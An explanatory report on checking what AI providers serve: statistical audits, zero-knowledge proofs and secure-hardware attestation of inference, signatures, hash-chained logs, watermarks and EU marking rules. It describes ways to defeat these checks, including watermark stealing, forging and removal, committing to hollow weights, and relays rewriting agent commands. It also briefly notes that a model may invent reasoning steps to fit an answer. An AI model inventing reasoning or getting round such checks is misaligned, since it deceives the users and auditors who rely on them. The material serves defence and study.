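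A difference in distribution doesn't reveal its cause. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five providers of Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero. Groq's scores were close to those of an unquantized model, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra had higher scores. The researchers found that Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older conversation format with an older system prompt. This probably explained much of the difference, so the higher scores didn't necessarily mean that these two providers were running a worse model.

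Bruckner's 2026 data included 34 cases in which two providers served the same model. In ten of them, the answers differed by more than his threshold, a distance that 95% of pairs of different models exceed. Two providers could therefore exceed the threshold and still be closer than most pairs of different models. For example, GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure and from OpenAI had a distance of 0.392, while the median for different models was 0.463. Bruckner overstates the result when he says the ten pairs differ more than two distinct models typically do. The most extreme pair, two providers of a small Llama model, did reach 0.716, well above that median. Bruckner notes that updated parameters or openly declared quantization could also cause such differences.

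Developers also have reason to run these checks, because poor service by a vendor can damage their model's reputation. Moonshot AI, which developed the open model Kimi K2, compared how different vendors' versions of the model called tools. According to Karvonen and colleagues, some vendors had only 61% to 72% similarity to the reference. These statistics are too coarse to identify the problem, though they indicate that there is one.

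A company can also fail to notice faults in its own service. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. It kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went undetected for weeks. Claude sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts, or made obvious syntax errors in code. The model was the right one, so a check of its internal states alone could have missed the fault. Token-DiFR checks for this kind of error. In simulations it detected a sampler that chose 1% of tokens incorrectly, though for Qwen3-30B-A3B the researchers had to give more weight to rare, large deviations.

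Anthropic could run such a check on its own servers, but its customers couldn't, because they don't have Claude's parameters. They could have used Gao and colleagues' method to compare new replies with ones saved before the bug appeared. That might have shown that the service had changed, but not whether the cause was a bug, a new model or a different prompt.

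## Proofs and secure hardware that show how an output was computed

Customers of a closed service can't rerun the model to check its answers because they don't have its weights (parameters), and a statistical audit can't verify a single answer, such as the one in the nurse's record. The provider can offer stronger evidence for each reply in two ways. It can supply a cryptographic proof that the reply follows from a fixed set of weights, or it can run the model on a processor that isolates the computation and signs a record of the program it loaded.

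### What the provider proves

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim as

y = F(W, x, r)

where W is the weights, x the prompt, r the seed for sampling, y the reply and F the model's computation. The provider first publishes a commitment to W, a short code that in practice fits only those weights. It then attaches a proof to each reply, which others can check without having W. If the proof also reveals nothing about W beyond the truth of the claim, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

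Checking a proof can take much less work than repeating the computation, because one random test can cover many calculations. Suppose a layer multiplies the input (4, 1) by two rows of weights, (3, 5) and (2, 7). The correct results are 17 and 15, but the provider claims 17 and 16. A checker picks random multipliers, say 6 and 1, and combines the rows into 6 × (3, 5) + 1 × (2, 7) = (20, 37). Multiplying this by the input gives 117, but combining the claimed results the same way gives 6 × 17 + 16 = 118, so the claim is false. The test misses an error only if the multipliers cancel it out, and Sable draws them from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities. In a real proof, the checker never sees the rows, so the provider supplies the combined values and shows that they match its commitment.

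### One layer, step by step

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves a model's computation one layer at a time. The provider first commits to the weights with a Merkle tree. It hashes each block of weights (a hash is a short code that changes if any bit of the block changes), repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left, and publishes that hash, called the root. With eight blocks, it can later show that one of them belongs to the tree by supplying only three other hashes. When a request arrives, the provider runs the model and also commits to the numbers that enter and leave each layer. These commitments include a random number, so they reveal nothing about the values.

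The computation has to use whole numbers, because proof systems work with integers modulo a large prime. With eight binary digits after the point, 11.25 is stored as 11.25 × 256 = 2,880. Addition and multiplication are easy to do in this form, but functions such as the exponential in the softmax are not. Wang replaces each of these functions with a table of 65,536 precomputed values, and the proof shows that each input-output pair the provider used is in the table.

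Arithmetic modulo a prime could also let someone pass off a false result, because numbers wrap around when they reach the prime. Modulo 13, for instance, 3 × 5 equals 2. Sable uses a prime of about 2.1 billion, and its proofs include limits on the size of the numbers at every step, so a false result can't pass by wrapping around.

The provider then generates a proof for each layer that the committed output follows from the committed input and the weights under the published root. It derives the random multipliers by hashing everything it has already committed to, so it cannot choose the committed values to suit the multipliers.

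Finally, the auditor compares the root with the one announced for the model, verifies each layer's proof, and checks that each layer's output commitment is the next layer's input commitment. Without this last check, the provider could run the layers on unrelated inputs and still produce a valid proof for each one. The last commitment also has to match the text the nurse received.

### Proving costs from 2024 to 2026

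*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 803 seconds to prove one pass of Llama-2-13B on an Nvidia A100. For Llama-2-7B, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives a proving time of 388 seconds and a 183 kB proof that takes 2.4 seconds to check.

NanoZK, first posted in March 2026, has reached only much smaller sizes. Wang measured complete layers up to a width of 128 numbers per token, where one layer took 94 seconds on a CPU, and attention alone up to a width of 256, where it took 184 seconds. GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, has a width of 768. For that size, Wang projects 68 seconds per layer on a GPU, or about 14 minutes for all 12 layers, which looks optimistic. Scaling the 184 seconds by the square of the width and dividing by 30, the largest speed-up Wang assumes, gives 55 seconds for attention alone,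 compared with 25 in the projection. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured whole GPT-2 models, using a different proof system on 32 CPU threads. With only 16 tokens of text, the smallest model took 104 seconds and the Large version took 526.

Two systems from November 2026, FlashProve and Solberg's Sable, handle far larger models. Anthropic built FlashProve with outside collaborators, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives its main results.

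| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters (about 17 billion active per token) | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | 44 tokens per second (4,096 tokens in 92.5 s) |
| Proving time compared with inference | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Proof size | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
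| Time to check on one CPU core or thread | 21 s | 19 s |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two overhead ratios aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM on eight GPUs, a fast commercial-style set-up, while Solberg compared Sable with Sable's own integer engine. FlashProve also gains speed by proving 24 requests together, so a batch takes nearly four minutes. Still, progress has been fast. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model. At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, a hospital could afford proofs for selected dosage questions, though probably not for every message.

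### The integer model is a different model

A proof applies to the integer version of a model, which doesn't always produce the same words as the floating-point original. On encyclopedia text, Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely token as the 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions. Solberg reports that FlashProve's integer version had a different most likely token from its 16-bit model at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. A provider that wants to prove its replies therefore has to serve the integer version, rather than generate replies on its usual server and try to prove them afterwards.

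Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on exam questions and school mathematics, so users may not lose much accuracy. The integer version also removes numerical noise, because exact integer sums don't depend on the order of addition.

### Sampling, stopping and hidden prompts

A proof that covers only the model's layers shows that the logits are correct, but the provider could still pick whichever tokens it prefers. Sable prevents this by computing the seed from the prompt, the weight commitment, the sampling settings and a random number that the customer supplies, so that the proof also covers each draw. A provider could still refuse to answer until a customer's new number gave a seed it liked, so Solberg suggests that customers count refusals.

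Sable's proof also covers where the reply ends. If the model wrote "Give 11.25 ml, but check for kidney disease first" and the provider delivered only the first three words, each delivered word would be genuine. Sable would still reject the reply because it neither ends with the model's stop token nor reaches the agreed maximum length. Solberg writes that FlashProve would accept a truncated reply as a valid shorter one, and that by default a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely continuation of the preceding text. Solberg is describing a competitor, but Infobae also reports that FlashProve covers only deterministic decoding.

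With Sable, customers must see the full sequence of tokens, including any system prompt, and a proof for a sequence with a secret addition fails their check. Song's design instead lets the provider commit to a hidden prompt, so customers can tell that it hasn't changed without seeing it.

### Which weights the commitment identifies

Anyone can compute the correct root for an open-weight model from the published files, but for a closed model, the root shows only that the provider used the same weights each time. If an independent evaluator tested the model under the same root, customers know they are getting the model the evaluator tested. Without such an evaluation, the weights could be almost anything. Song describes the "Hollow-LLM" attack, in which a provider commits to weights that are mostly zeros or have some other simple structure. The model has the advertised size and every proof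 is valid, but running it takes much less computation.

Sable isn't suitable for closed models because each proof reveals a small random sample of encoded weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct all the weights. FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time a proof takes might leak information about the weights.

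Users must also trust the verifier, the program that checks the proof. FlashProve proves the properties of its protocol in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and includes a slow reference verifier written in Lean. The Lean proofs do not cover the fast verifier meant for everyday use, although it agreed with the reference verifier on every test.

### Proving a random part of the computation

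Song, an independent researcher with no part in FlashProve, tries to avoid the integer model altogether. The provider serves replies with its normal floating-point software, commits to a record of the computation, and proves only randomly selected parts of it, allowing for rounding. If a share σ of the computation is bad, the chance that k random samples all miss it is

(1 − σ)ᵏ

With σ at 0.5 and 105 samples, this is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A provider that retried 2⁶⁴ times would still have about a 1 in 2⁴¹ chance of succeeding.

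But at this setting a provider may skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would make proving take about 6.6 times as much work, and the method is already slow. For Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, generating a proof took about 570 seconds, compared with 5.5 seconds for the reply itself, even with a weaker setting that depends on an outside source of randomness.

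Song therefore proposes proving about 1% of replies, chosen after the provider has committed to all of them. A provider that cheated on 500 replies would have a 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%, chance of escaping detection. This could deter a company from routinely swapping models, but it gives the nurse little assurance about any one answer.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method in which the provider commits to its record of the computation in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the values along one path through the network. The customer checks those values in about 12 milliseconds but could miss an error elsewhere in the network.

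### Secure hardware and remote attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor whose memory the machine's owner can't read or change. Cai and colleagues describe a service that uses one TEE in an Intel or AMD main processor to run a protected virtual machine, and another in an Nvidia GPU to protect the model's calculations.

Remote attestation lets a distant customer find out what is running inside:

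1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the operating system's core, the start-up files and the start-up settings. The result is called the measurement. The start-up files include a program that checks the disk, so the measurement indirectly covers the rest of the software too.
2. The inference program creates a pair of cryptographic keys inside the TEE. It also hashes the weights and checks that they match the name of the model.
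3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, using a key that customers can trace to the manufacturer.
4. The hospital's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with the value for the published source code. It then encrypts the nurse's question so that only the program inside the TEE can read it.

The encrypted connection is essential. Otherwise, a provider could show the hospital a genuine report from one machine and answer its questions on another.

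Cai and colleagues measured the overhead with Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100:

| | Without a TEE | With a TEE | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token, 1 request | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |
| Time to first token, 64 requests | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |
| Throughput, 1 request | 117 tokens per second | 99 tokens per second | 15% |
| Throughput, 64 requests | 971 tokens per second | 943 tokens per second | 3% |

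The last row matters most to a busy provider. The test used one small model on a single GPU, so the overhead could differ for a large model spread over several. Even an overhead of 15% is far less than that of a proof, and a TEE lets the model run in its usual floating-point format.

In return, customers must trust the manufacturer's signing keys, its firmware (the built-in software that controls the chip) and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from signals such as timing, according to Song. Researchers have published physical attacks on such hardware, and the provider being checked usually has the machine in its own building. Someone also has to inspect the inference program, because attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it does what the provider claims. Cai and colleagues conclude that the program must be open source, although the weights can stay private.

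### What the two guarantees have in common

A proof is better for someone who trusts neither the provider nor the chip maker, or who needs evidence that outsiders can check years later. A TEE is more practical for most services, as long as customers trust the manufacturer and the program's source code is public. Attestation covers the computation only while the text is inside the TEE. Protecting the nurse's record afterwards requires a signature on the reply itself.

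Either method could expose a provider that secretly used a smaller model. But if the model the provider committed to is bad at arithmetic and calculates the wrong dose, the output would still pass verification.

A proof can't establish that a reasoning trace is faithful either. It would confirm that the committed weights produced every token of the trace, but that would be true even if the model had invented the steps to fit the answer.

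Whether a system samples fairly depends on how it is built. An attested program that draws its own random numbers can sample fairly, but only if the operator can neither choose the seed nor generate several replies and deliver the one it prefers.

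## Detecting changes to text after it is generated

Suppose the provider ran the right model and it answered 11.25 ml, but a week later the nurse's record reads 112.5 ml. A test for the text's origin might correctly report that Claude wrote almost all of it, even though no model wrote that dose. Watermarks provide evidence of where a text came from, while hashes and digital signatures reveal whether it has changed since.

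### Hashes and digital signatures

If the hospital keeps a hash of the original answer, it can later hash the record and compare the two hashes. Any edit changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash under a modern hash function. But someone who can replace both the record and the stored hash can hide an edit.

A digital signature prevents this. The provider signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key but can't use that key to create a new signature.

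As with reasoning blocks, a signature on the text alone doesn't stop someone from moving the signed text, for example into another child's record. The provider should therefore sign the answer together with the question, the patient's reference number and the time.

Signature checks also fail after harmless changes. The hospital's software might add a line break or turn "ml" into "mL", and the hash would no longer match. The two sides can agree to standardise the text before hashing it, such as by ignoring extra spaces, but the signature then can't detect any change that standardising removes. Ignoring punctuation would be dangerous here, because 11.25 and 1125 would have the same hash.

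Partial quotation causes a similar problem, since a doctor who has only one sentence of a signed page can't recompute the hash of the whole page. The provider could hash each sentence and sign the root of a Merkle tree built from those hashes. The doctor could then check the sentence using only a few other hashes and the signed root. However, the check would still pass if someone quoted the dose and left out a warning in the next sentence.

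### Hash-chained logs

An agent's work consists of many steps, and someone who wants to hide a mistake might delete or reorder entries in its log as well as edit them. A hash chain protects the sequence by including the previous hash in each new one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, H is the hash function and ‖ means concatenation. A toy hash can show how a change spreads. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the new entry and keeps the remainder after division by 97. The chain starts from zero.

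| Log entry | Original hash | Hash after someone changes 18 to 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight: 18 | 18 | 28 |
| Dose in mg: 270 | 52 | 71 |
| Volume in hundredths of a ml: 1125 | 21 | 28 |

The edit affects only the first entry, but every later hash changes too. An auditor who has a trusted copy of the final hash, 21, can therefore check the whole log. It would be easy to find other entries that produce the same final hash with this toy hash function, but not with a real one.

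Someone who controls the log can still edit an entry and recompute all the hashes after it, or remove the latest entries and leave a valid shorter chain. To make such changes detectable, the hospital has to regularly send the latest hash to someone outside its control. If it does so every hour, an insider can rewrite at most the past hour's entries without detection. The chain also can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything the agent did.

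### The green-list watermark

A watermark puts the evidence in the choice of words, so it needs no separate code or log. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple version. Before the model picks each token, the software hashes the previous token and uses the hash to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then adds a constant, δ, to the logits of the green tokens.

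If δ is 2 and two tokens are equally likely, one green and one red, the green token's probability rises from 50% to 88%. The effect is much smaller when one token is much more likely than the other, but a green token with a 1% chance against a red one with 99% would still rise to about 7%, which could matter if the two tokens were digits in a dose.

A detector that knows the hashing rule can recreate the lists without running the model. It counts the green tokens, g, in a text of T tokens and calculates

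z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. A person who knows nothing about the lists should pick green tokens about as often as chance predicts, which gives a z near zero. With γ at 0.5 and 130 green tokens out of 200, z is 30/√50, or 4.24. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which unmarked text should exceed only about three times in 100,000.

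In their test with a small model, 200-token texts contained an average of 159.5 green tokens, and the detector found 98.4% of the texts. Most of the texts it missed were predictable, such as passages the model had memorised, which left the watermark few token choices to influence.

The calculated false-positive rate assumes that tokens are independent. But a phrase that happens to be green counts again each time a writer repeats it, so the detector should count it only once. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also finds that the z-score is imprecise and gives more false positives than expected.

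### Small edits, large edits and removal

Suppose the 200-token text with 130 green tokens includes advice to the nurse to "increase" a dose, and someone changes the word to "decrease". If this replaces a green token with a red one, the count falls to 129 and z to 4.10. The changed word also determines the green list for the next token, and if that token turns red too, z falls to 3.96. This text falls just below the threshold only because it started close to it. In a text with the average of 159.5 green tokens, losing two would lower z only from 8.4 to 8.1, so the detector would report the watermark with almost the same confidence even though the edit had reversed the meaning.

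A watermark that survives ordinary editing can't be used to show that the wording is unchanged. Developers want watermarks to survive editing because a mark that disappeared after one correction would be of little use for identifying AI-generated text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that removing a strict version of their watermark, which bans red tokens completely, requires changing roughly a quarter of the tokens in a long text.

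OpenAI's textGrain, a watermark from October 2026, is easier to remove. Desmarais reports in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules* that OpenAI found replacing 10% of the words in 400-token passages with synonyms reduced detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing up to 25% reduced it to 17%. The contrast with the 2023 calculation isn't surprising, because that calculation assumed every token in the original was green, while a commercial watermark has to leave the model free to write naturally. Changing one word in a textGrain passage can also disrupt the signal at several positions.

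For the nurse, the watermark is sensitive to the wrong changes. It would still be there after someone moved a decimal point and made the advice dangerous, but it might disappear if a quarter of the text were reworded without changing the advice.

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, under certain assumptions, a determined attacker can remove any watermark. The attacker must be able to make small changes to a text and judge whether each new version is as good as the last. If such changes can eventually reach most of the good answers to a question, the final text will be close to a random choice among them. The detector can't flag most of these answers without also flagging a great deal of unmarked text. The argument is convincing for essays, which have many good versions, but weaker for a short dosage instruction, which has few, though such a text also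 has little room for a watermark.

### Forged watermarks

A watermark can also make a provider appear responsible for statements its model never made. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that someone can make a few harmful edits to a model's watermarked text without removing the watermark. This works because the watermark is robust to edits, so better secrecy wouldn't prevent it.

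Attackers can also forge a watermark from scratch. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) estimated a watermark's hidden rules by studying a model's outputs. For less than $50, they could imitate and remove the watermarks they tested, with an average success rate above 80%. The experiments used earlier watermarks, so the figures may not apply to current commercial ones, but the results are a good reason not to treat a detected watermark as a signature.

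If a provider publishes its watermarking rule, anyone can check a text for the mark, but anyone can also write text that passes. *An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* (2024) proposes separate neural networks for writing and detecting the mark, so that a provider can release the detector without the generator. This makes forgery harder but doesn't prevent someone from editing text that already has the mark.

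*Bileve* (2024) addresses such edits by combining two signals. The first is a signature hidden in the word choices, which stops matching when someone changes the text. The second is a coarser pattern that can still indicate the source after the signature fails. In principle, the hospital could use both to determine that a record came from the model and that someone had changed it. However, harmless reformatting could still break the signature, and a short answer might not contain enough free word choices to hold one.

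### Watermarks in commercial models

Google DeepMind introduced SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024 and tested it on live traffic to its Gemini models. The software runs a tournament between candidate tokens drawn from the model's probabilities, in which a secret key and the preceding few tokens determine the winners. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) reports that users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini answers did not differ significantly.

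Claude uses a version of the same method. Anthropic explains that the key replaces the usual source of randomness when several words would do equally well, so it has no effect when only one word is right. The digits of a correctly calculated dose would therefore carry almost no watermark, although the nurse most needs to protect them.

By early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for 19 models, including several released before the company began marking text. On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes the temperature or certain other sampling settings. This fits the method, because greedy decoding leaves no random choices for the key to determine. Anthropic warns that a detected mark doesn't prove Claude was the original author, since a person may have asked it to translate or proofread their work.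 It also warns that someone may have changed the content afterwards.

According to Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (2026), OpenAI's textGrain watermark is on by default only for eligible ChatGPT and Codex output in the European Union. Desmarais reports that the detector finds about 80% of marked 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Suppose a school checks 1,000 passages of 200 tokens, of which 100 carry the watermark. The detector would flag about 80 of those and nine of the other 900, so about one in ten flagged passages would not carry the watermark.

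Anthropic offers its text detector only to eligible organisations, such as regulators and fact-checkers, and OpenAI offers its own only to approved researchers and expert organisations, so the nurse would probably not be able to check her own record.

Outsiders also have trouble confirming that a watermark exists. Desyatirikov (2026, *Watermark Claims Under Test*) tested Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked, using a published test that doesn't need the watermark key. The test found no watermark in any of ten configurations. Experiments on a small open model suggested one possible reason. SynthID-Text skips the watermark when a short sequence of tokens has already occurred, to avoid repeating the same bias. If the software also counts sequences in the prompt, a test that has the model copy text from the prompt will measure a token choice made without the watermark.

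In a redesigned test, each model had to write out a 40-digit number and then choose a word. On Fable, the probability of a particular word varied by 57 percentage points depending on the last digit, compared with 7 and 12 points on two Claude models that had no announced watermark at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance. The probability also varied by 59 points on an unmarked Qwen model. Anthropic later added watermarks to the other two Claude models, and one of them then showed a shift as large as Fable's without any refusals. This makes a watermark the likelier explanation, but the amount of work required shows how much outsiders depend on the provider's own detector.

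### Signed metadata

The C2PA standard, from an industry coalition, attaches a signed record to a file that describes where the file came from. This record, called a manifest or Content Credential, can include a hash of the content, so if the content is later changed, it no longer matches the hash. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification describes these signatures as a way to make tampering evident, which a watermark doesn't do.

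The C2PA standard was easiest to apply to images and other files that have a place for metadata, which plain text lacks. PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* lists three methods in version 2.4 of the standard: a visible block in structured text such as source code, an element in a web page, and invisible characters in unstructured text.

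The invisible characters are variation selectors, which normally adjust the appearance of the character before them. There are 256 of them, enough to represent each possible byte with one character (Constable and Hadley, 2026, *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*). A manifest of 2,000 bytes would add about 2,000 invisible characters to the nurse's short answer. They can survive copying and pasting, but software that cleans up unusual characters could delete them. According to Docs.rs' *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the specification recommends this method only when no other is feasible.

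Someone can also hide a change by removing the manifest, and the hospital would notice only if it expected every answer to have one. Anthropic attaches Content Credentials to supported files but relies on the watermark for ordinary text, so a reply that the nurse copies from a chat window has a sign of its origin but no protection against edits.

### Intermediaries that can rewrite answers

The text may change even before the nurse sees it. Many customers reach models through a router or relay, a service that forwards each request to one of several providers. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that such a service ends the customer's encrypted connection and opens another to the provider. The service can therefore read the question and answer, and the customer can't tell whether it returned the provider's exact response.

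The response an agent receives may be a command rather than advice, and a coding agent will run an altered command with the developer's own permissions.

*Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) argues that examining a response can't reveal whether a relay has changed it. The relay can change the important part and have the model write the rest of the reply around it. The model still wrote the prose, so a statistical audit finds nothing unusual and any watermark would probably be intact. Encryption between each pair of computers doesn't help, because the customer has authorised the relay to read the traffic.

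The paper proposes that the provider sign its responses and the agent check them. Requests need protection too, because if a relay changed the child's weight before the request reached the provider, the provider would sign a dose for the wrong weight. Including the request in the signed text would let the nurse's software detect the change. Another option is to run the relay inside attested secure hardware.

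These papers show that relays can rewrite answers, but they do not measure how often this happens. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), a study of relays, cites an industry survey that sent 625 probes to 171 services over 14 days. The survey tested for substituted models rather than edited answers and averaged fewer than four probes per service, so it would be a poor basis for estimating how often relays rewrite text.

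### The European marking duty

Watermarks spread quickly in 2026 mainly because of Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect that it is artificial. Weil, Gotshal & Manges' *Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-Generated Content* (2026) lists exceptions for tools that assist with editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied.

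Article 50(4) requires deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, to disclose deepfakes and any AI-generated text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The law firms Paul, Weiss and Ropes & Gray describe a staggered timetable, after an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed part of the marking duty:

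| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50, including the marking duty for newly launched generative systems |
| 2 December 2026 | The marking duty for generative systems already on the market before 2 August |
| 2 February 2027 | The duty to make watermark detection interoperable |

On 10 June 2026, the European Commission published the final version of a voluntary code of practice that suggests how to comply. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Publishes Final Code Of Practice* (2026), the code's central conclusion is that no single marking technique is currently good enough. Signatories must use at least two layers of marking where necessary, such as metadata and a watermark, and offer a way to detect the marks. Silicon Canals reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the code as an adequate route to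 compliance. Garina (2026) notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that signing it doesn't guarantee compliance, because the authorities decide whether a company has met the legal requirements.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that, according to one of the code's co-chairs, watermarking could reduce the quality of texts shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. The nurse's answer would be well below that length. For longer texts, Desmarais points out that the law sets no clear benchmark for how well a watermark must work, so it is uncertain whether a detection rate of 80% is enough.

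Article 50(2) concerns only whether AI generated or manipulated the content. It doesn't require providers to show that a text is still as the model wrote it. A provider with a perfect detector could therefore comply fully even if the nurse's record changed from 11.25 ml to 112.5 ml, and the hospital would need its own signatures or logs to detect the change.
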